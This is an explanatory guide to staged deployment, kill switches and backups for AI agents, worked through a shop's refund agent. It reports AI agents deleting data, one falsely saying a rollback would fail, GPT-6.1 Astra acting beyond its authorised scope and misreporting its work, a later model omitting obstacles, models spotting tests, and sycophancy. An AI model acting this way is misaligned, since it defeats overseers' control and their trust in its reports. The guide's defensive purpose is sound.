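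A delay also helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough. Customers won't report pending refunds they aren't owed, so the shop has to check for those itself.

### Reversal that someone has tried

A deployer should find out whether it can undo an agent's actions before it needs to, and it shouldn't rely on asking the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but that he recovered the data. According to The Stack (2025), Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to it.

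More than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane thought Railway kept the backups inside the volume, because the documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere in case of a disaster.

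By then it was Saturday, and rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Its newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

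The shop can test its own backup by restoring last night's copy to a spare computer, timing the restore and checking that yesterday's last order is there. It should keep the backups under a login that the agent can't use. Restoring a backup also removes the good work done since it was made, along with the bad. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that each checkpoint includes the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases, so going back to noon could undo a whole afternoon's changes.

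The shop can't recover a refund by restoring a backup. It could ask the recipients of 50 wrong refunds to return the money and count how many do. If ten do, it should plan on recovering about a fifth of such losses.

### A kill switch that doesn't call the model

A kill switch has to work while the agent is misbehaving, so it can't depend on the model following an instruction, as Lemkin's code freeze did. The shop can have the harness check an on/off setting before every tool request. The shop should also be able to disable the agent's login at the payment system, which works even if the harness has failed. The order freeze that prevented crashes in the simulated stock market also took effect without any action by the model.

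The switch limits harm that builds up over minutes or hours. It couldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds. Using it also delays every valid refund, about 83 requests an hour. It fails if the agent has a second credential or has started another program that keeps running after the agent stops.

The shop has to use the kill switch to find out whether it works, and the first thing to test is who can use it. Any clerk on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, because the shop can't stop it at 3 a.m. if only an engineer who is asleep has the password. Restarting the agent can require a manager. A fair test is to ask the most junior person on the night shift, without warning, to stop the agent.

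The shop should then measure the time from the clerk's decision to the last payment. Suppose false claims are costing $10,000 an hour. If the clerk needs 30 minutes to find someone with the password and the switch takes two minutes to work, the shop loses another $5,333. If she can use the switch herself, the shop loses $333. Giving her access saves $5,000, much more than a faster switch would.

Readers can't answer these questions from surveys of how many firms lack a kill switch, because a firm that says it has one may never have tried it. The company that commissioned the survey may also sell kill switches, so readers should check who paid for the survey before relying on its figure.

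The hardest part of the test concerns refunds already under way. The shop can start 20 small refunds to its own cards and stop the agent while they are at different stages. Refunds that the harness hasn't sent should stay unsent. Refunds queued at the payment system may still go out unless someone cancels them, just as pausing a trading agent may leave its orders open. Refunds that the harness has sent but the payment system hasn't confirmed may or may not have gone through, and Schrock's draft distinguishes this unknown outcome from a payment that never started. If the agent treats these refunds as failed after a restart, it will pay some customers twice. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference number and having the payment system reject any number it has already paid.

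## Widening an agent's authority in stages

Even if its caps and kill switch work, the shop still has to find out how good its agent is. Staged deployment means widening the agent's authority in steps, each depending on evidence from the one before. California, for example, requires companies to test driverless cars with a safety driver before testing them without one. For an agent that works through software, five stages are usually enough.

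| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | What to watch | What sends the agent back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests on past cases | A written policy, and old cases with agreed right answers | Wrong decisions and attempts at forbidden actions | It stays here until it passes |
| 2. Shadow mode | An affordable error rate on old cases it hasn't seen | Disagreements with the people doing the work | Clearly more errors than on the old cases |
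| 3. Approval of every action | A similar error rate on live cases | Proposals that reviewers reject, and planted errors they miss | A serious error, or a kind of case the tests left out |
| 4. Unreviewed action on a small share, under low limits | Thousands of checked cases with no serious error, and limits that someone has tested | Every decision, rechecked the same day | A serious error, or a cap reached without a good explanation |
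| 5. Wider authority | Several weeks at stage 4, including busy days | A random sample, complaints and a weekly rerun of old cases | The same, or a new model, prompt or tool |

In shadow mode the agent decides live cases, but software records its decisions instead of carrying them out.

The deployer should write down the pass marks before each stage starts, because a manager who has already promised savings will find reasons to accept a disappointing result. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a stricter rule for AI training, under which companies would have to document their safety evidence before they continue any major training run. A shop needs only one page that lists what the agent may do next, the evidence for allowing it and what would reverse the decision.

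Researchers have published similar schemes. Bilal and colleagues attach a budget, rollout rules and rollback duties to each level of autonomy. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose six phases from specification to monitoring, with risk-based decision gates, and acknowledge that nobody has tested the scheme in practice. No study seems to compare companies that widened their agents' authority in stages with companies that didn't, so the case for staging is based on arithmetic and individual decisions.

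### The shop's agent, stage by stage

**Past cases.** The shop tests the agent on 500 old refund requests from all twelve months, after two clerks agree on the right decision for each. The agent wrongly pays 30 of them, or 6%, mostly because it misreads the rule on exchanged goods. Engineers rewrite the rule. The shop then tests the agent on 500 different requests, because a better score on the first 500 might only mean that the engineers had fixed those cases. This time it wrongly pays ten, or 2%.

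If a clerk asked the customer for a photograph and the agent would have asked for the order number, the old conversation contains no answer to the agent's question. OpenAI avoids this problem by replaying one turn at a time. It takes a recent conversation, removes the old model's reply, has the new model write its own and checks that reply for misbehaviour. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method, and the repost *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) gives the steps.

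The team tried this on about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. The team fixed its predictions in advance for only one of the four models and already knew the real results for the other three. The 92% may therefore be slightly too high, but it is still far above the result for standard tests.

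**Shadow mode.** For two weeks, clerks decide all 2,000 requests a day as before. The agent decides them too, but the shop has given it a refund tool that only records the amount. The agent and the clerks disagree on 60 requests a day. A senior clerk settles these in three hours without being told who made which decision, and finds that the agent would have wrongly paid 40 and the clerks wrongly paid 20. She also rechecks a few requests on which they agreed, in case both made the same mistake.

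Customers can't argue with an agent in shadow mode, so the shop still doesn't know whether they can talk it into anything.

**Approval of every action.** The agent now writes to customers and prepares each refund, and a clerk accepts or rejects it. Some brokers start customers' trading agents the same way. If the clerks catch 80% of wrong payments, they reject about 32 a day. If that number drops to ten, the agent may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading. The planted errors show which happened. If the clerks now catch only a quarter of them, the agent is no better than it was.

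**A small share.** Each day the shop picks 100 at random from the 1,800 refund requests for up to $150, and the agent decides them alone. These refunds average about $39, so the software caps the agent's daily total at $5,000, the most the shop could lose in a day even if every payment were wrong. A clerk rechecks all 100 the same evening and finds about two wrong payments, worth $78 in total.

The shop counts an error as serious if it costs more than $500 or if its cause could repeat across many cases. If the agent refunds one customer $39 twice because a confirmation got lost, the loss is small, but the same fault could double thousands of refunds. The agent then needs approval again until engineers have fixed the fault.

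After four weeks, the agent's workload rises from 100 requests a day to 300, then 900, then all 1,800, with about a week at each level. Going straight from 100 to 1,800 would multiply the daily cost of any undiscovered fault by 18. Clerks still approve refunds above $150 and check 100 random decisions a day. When the shop also wants the agent to create discount codes, that power starts at stage one, because a good record on refunds doesn't show that the agent can handle discounts.

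### The rule of three

The agent makes enough ordinary errors for the shop to measure their rate easily. Serious errors are harder to measure because the agent may make none during the trial, even if their true rate is above zero.

Suppose that each case has the same small chance *p* of a serious error, and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no serious error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

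1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3.

The bound is therefore

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and RAND's figure of 275 million miles comes from it. The shop can collect 3,000 cases in a day and a half. If all of them are clean, it can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need 3 million clean cases, which would take 1,500 days, or just over four years.

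A case counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a serious error in it. The shop will notice an emptied bank account without checking for it, but it may not notice a false promise to a customer unless a clerk checks the case. At 100 checks a day, the 3,000 cases take 30 days, instead of a day and a half without checks. If the clerk catches only 80% of serious errors, 3,000 clean cases support an upper bound of one in 800 on the rate of serious errors, and she needs 3,750 clean cases to support a bound of one in 1,000.

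A record with one serious error is still useful. With one error in *n* cases, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would need around 4,700 cases instead of 3,000. The shop may restart the count only if engineers have found and fixed the cause. Otherwise the agent could pass by chance, because even one that fails once in 1,000 cases will eventually handle 3,000 in a row without an error.

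Under the rule, *p* is at most 3/*n*, so the next *n* cases could include about three serious errors, however long the clean record is. After a clean year, the shop can't rule out three disasters in the next year, which would cost $300,000 at $100,000 each. A limit that holds each loss to $5,000 would reduce the total to $15,000 and take an engineer perhaps an afternoon to add. Staging can therefore measure errors that happen daily or weekly, but the shop has to rely on limits for rare disasters.

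OpenAI has the same problem with far more data. It says its replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Under the rule of three, showing that a behaviour is rarer than that would take 600,000 messages with no instances of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and also describes using other agents to provoke failures by repeatedly changing the task. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't give a rate because the searching agents picked the cases for being difficult.

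### What makes a clean record worth less

The rule of three assumes that the trial cases are independent and that later cases will resemble them. In practice neither is quite true.

If 3,000 requests consist of 300 groups of ten nearly identical ones, such as ten complaints about the same kettle lid, the agent will tend to get each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The formula given earlier for forecasters who share their errors applies here. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, ten requests provide only as much evidence as about 1.8 independent ones. The 3,000 requests then provide as much evidence as about 545 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to one in 180.

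Customers also change their behavior once they learn how the agent behaves. This is especially hard to see at the small-share stage, because a fraudster whose story would fool the agent reaches it only one time in 18. Otherwise he meets a clerk, so he may conclude that the story doesn't work. When the shop lets the agent decide all 1,800 requests, the same story works every time. Four weeks without fraud at the small-share stage are therefore weak evidence about the next stage. The shop could pay a few people to try to cheat the agent before widening its authority, and should expect more real attempts afterwards.

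A trial from March to May includes no Christmas returns. Testing the agent on old January requests helps, but it has never handled that month without review. There are more requests in January, and many come from people who received the item as a present and have no order number. The shop can lower its caps, or go back to requiring approval for unusual cases, until the agent has handled a January.

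A model update can make all the evidence out of date at once. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, writes shorter answers by default than earlier models, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI suggests developers revisit their old instructions. When it is unclear what the user wants, the model may also propose a next step and wait for confirmation. That is sensible when a person is there to reply, but a refund agent working at 3 a.m. could leave the case open until morning. OpenAI's service for developers also now drops the model's earlier reasoning when it detects that a developer's software has edited the conversation. Software that shortens long histories might trigger this.

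After any of these changes, the record built up with the old model no longer describes the agent, even though the change isn't a fault. OpenAI similarly says of its own safety tests that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The shop should keep using the version it tested until it has run the new one through the old requests and a few days of shadow mode. It should then start the new version on a small share of requests.

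Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. When asked, a model identified standard safety tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being watched. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for choosing between models, though less useful for predicting an error rate.

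This is a reason for the shop to use real requests and avoid signs that the agent is being tested, such as 500 customers all writing on the same morning or a payment tool returning responses in the wrong format. The small-share stage avoids such signs better than any test can, because its 100 requests are ordinary work.

### McDonald's and the drive-through

McDonald's began testing automated voice ordering at its drive-throughs before the current generation of language models. It reported that in an early trial at ten Chicago restaurants, the software got 85% of orders right and staff had to step in on about a fifth. In 2021 it partnered with IBM to develop the system, and the test grew to more than 100 restaurants. According to CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders — for now*, the stated goal was to find out whether voice ordering could simplify the crew's work and speed up service.

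In June 2024 McDonald's decided to end the partnership. Restaurant Technology News' *McDonald’s Pulls the Plug on Its AI-Powered Order-Taking Technology* (2024) quotes a company memo that set 26 July as the deadline for shutting the system off in every test restaurant. Customers had posted videos of the software misunderstanding them, and ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* mentions scores of complaints. According to the trade site CFO Dive, McDonald's still said the test had given it confidence that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future.

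Staging handles this kind of problem well. Errors were common, customers noticed them at the window, and the worst likely result was a wrong meal. McDonald's limited the software to about 100 of its more than 13,000 US restaurants, so the mistakes affected only a tiny share of its customers.

It is less clear why the test took three years. At 85% accuracy, about 30 of every 200 orders are wrong, and a single restaurant could measure that in a day. McDonald's was presumably waiting for the software to improve, but its stated goal included no number. A target accuracy with a deadline might have let the company decide sooner.

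Whoever sets such a target also has to define what it measures. Popeyes' British branch reported 97% accuracy in its own pilot, according to ABC News. If that means 97% of items were correct, a four-item order would be entirely correct only about 89% of the time.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a similar decision in September 2026, before any customer had used the product. On 28 September it said it would not go ahead with its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

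GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that the model had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. But in tests it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, or turned to outside tools when that was unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to the user.

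These two results probably have a common cause. An agent that pushes past obstacles will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles will be deliberate limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI as having to choose between persistence and avoiding unauthorised behaviour. A company that judged the model only by completed tasks would have seen an improvement and released it. The shop could make the same mistake if it judged a new model by the share of refund requests the model closes. It should separately count how often the agent attempts actions that its limits block, and treat a rise in that count as a reason to go back a stage, even if no money was lost.

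The press accounts rely on OpenAI's own tests and give no error rates, so an outsider can't judge how narrowly the model failed. Still, the decision followed a process much like the five stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in a closed environment, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and it can also be moved back. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI took an internal model offline for a time to build new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised the company for doing so but doubted that catching each new kind of misbehaviour would be enough in the long run.

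OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the planned October release of GPT-6.1. According to its system card, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Whichever version a deployer uses, it should therefore check the agent's account of its work against the payment records.

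### Whether the delay is worth it

The main argument for staging is that it keeps losses small while the deployer learns. Suppose the shop's agent has a fault that testing missed and wrongly pays 20% of requests. That would cost $24,000 a day at full scale but about $780 at the small-share stage, where the clerk who rechecks all 100 requests would find about 20 wrong payments the same evening.

But each week of staging delays the full benefit of the agent. The table gives the cost of this delay for the shop, assuming clerks are paid $20 an hour and catch 80% of the wrong payments they review.

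| Arrangement | Clerks' wages per day | Wrong payments per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide everything (stages 1 and 2) | $2,000 | $1,200 | $3,200 |
| Clerks approve everything (stage 3) | $1,333 | $480 | $1,813 |
| 100 requests unreviewed (stage 4) | $1,333 | $542 | $1,875 |
| Full authority up to $150 (stage 5) | $200 | $1,600 | $1,800 |

One week of tests and two of shadow mode cost the shop $1,400 a day more than the final arrangement, or $29,400. The next six weeks add only about $2,300, because having clerks approve every refund costs little more than the final arrangement, as long as they really catch 80%. Staging therefore costs the shop a little over $30,000, and its customers get slower answers.

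That cost is hard to justify for this shop on the 20% fault alone. At full scale the fault would cost an extra $21,600 a day, but the daily sample of 100 would reveal it on the first day. A shop with good caps and a daily sample could reasonably cut its three weeks of testing to one and save $19,600. This shop also collects evidence quickly, seeing 3,000 cases in a day and a half, while a business with 20 requests a day would need 150 days.

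It makes more sense to widen an agent's authority slowly where one day of failure could do harm that nobody can limit or reverse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* sorts deployments into four tiers by the harm they could do, with irreversible harm, as in health care, in the highest tier and scheduling in the second lowest. It places managing financial accounts between them, as significant but recoverable, though a refund seems harder to recover once it has gone out.

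It is unfair to demand a clean record from an agent, because the people it replaces make mistakes too. In the example, the clerks wrongly pay 1% of requests and the agent 2%, and the agent is still the cheaper choice. This point is also raised as an objection to staging, but the shop knows the clerks' error rate only from shadow mode, when the clerks and the agent decided the same requests. A company that skips this step has nothing to compare its agent with. The averages also leave out organised fraud, where fraudsters can reuse one story on the agent all night, though it may not fool the next clerk.

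Companies also worry that rivals will move first. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models hurt it competitively, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It proposes common standards so that more careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. OpenAI's claim that the pause hurt it is difficult to check. When Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6.2, OpenAI was claiming a lead over Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, so the delay can't have set it back very far.

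In ordinary business, early movers have often had to retreat. Fortune (2024) reports that Taco Bell embraced voice ordering about a month after McDonald's stopped, following more than two years of Taco Bell's own tests. A year later, Taco Bell's technology chief told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was reconsidering where to use it. Klarna went back to hiring people, and most businesses in the Sinch survey had shut down or scaled back a customer-service agent. British financial firms have been slower to give agents autonomy, and nobody has shown that this lost them customers. A first mover can still win where early users bring data or habits that last, but a shop seems unlikely to gain either by automating refunds nine weeks sooner.

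The most serious objection is that a clean pilot makes people overconfident. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's scores looked good in the usual checks and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI began rolling out the update on 25 April. It began withdrawing it on 28 April.

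OpenAI's small trial couldn't have caught the flattery problem, however long it ran, because it measured what people liked, and people like being flattered. A refund agent that is too generous would also pass a trial judged by customer ratings. A trial can also miss problems because it is too unlike the real job, as Summer Yue's test inbox was.

OpenAI needed to give more weight to the testers who disagreed with the scores, and Yue needed a lock on the delete function. Skipping the pilot wouldn't have helped in either case. Each time the shop plans to widen the agent's authority, it can first ask the clerk who rechecks the agent's decisions what worries her, and let her delay the change for a week even if the numbers look fine. It should also keep its caps on after the pilot ends, when a manager who has just seen four good weeks will be most tempted to remove them.
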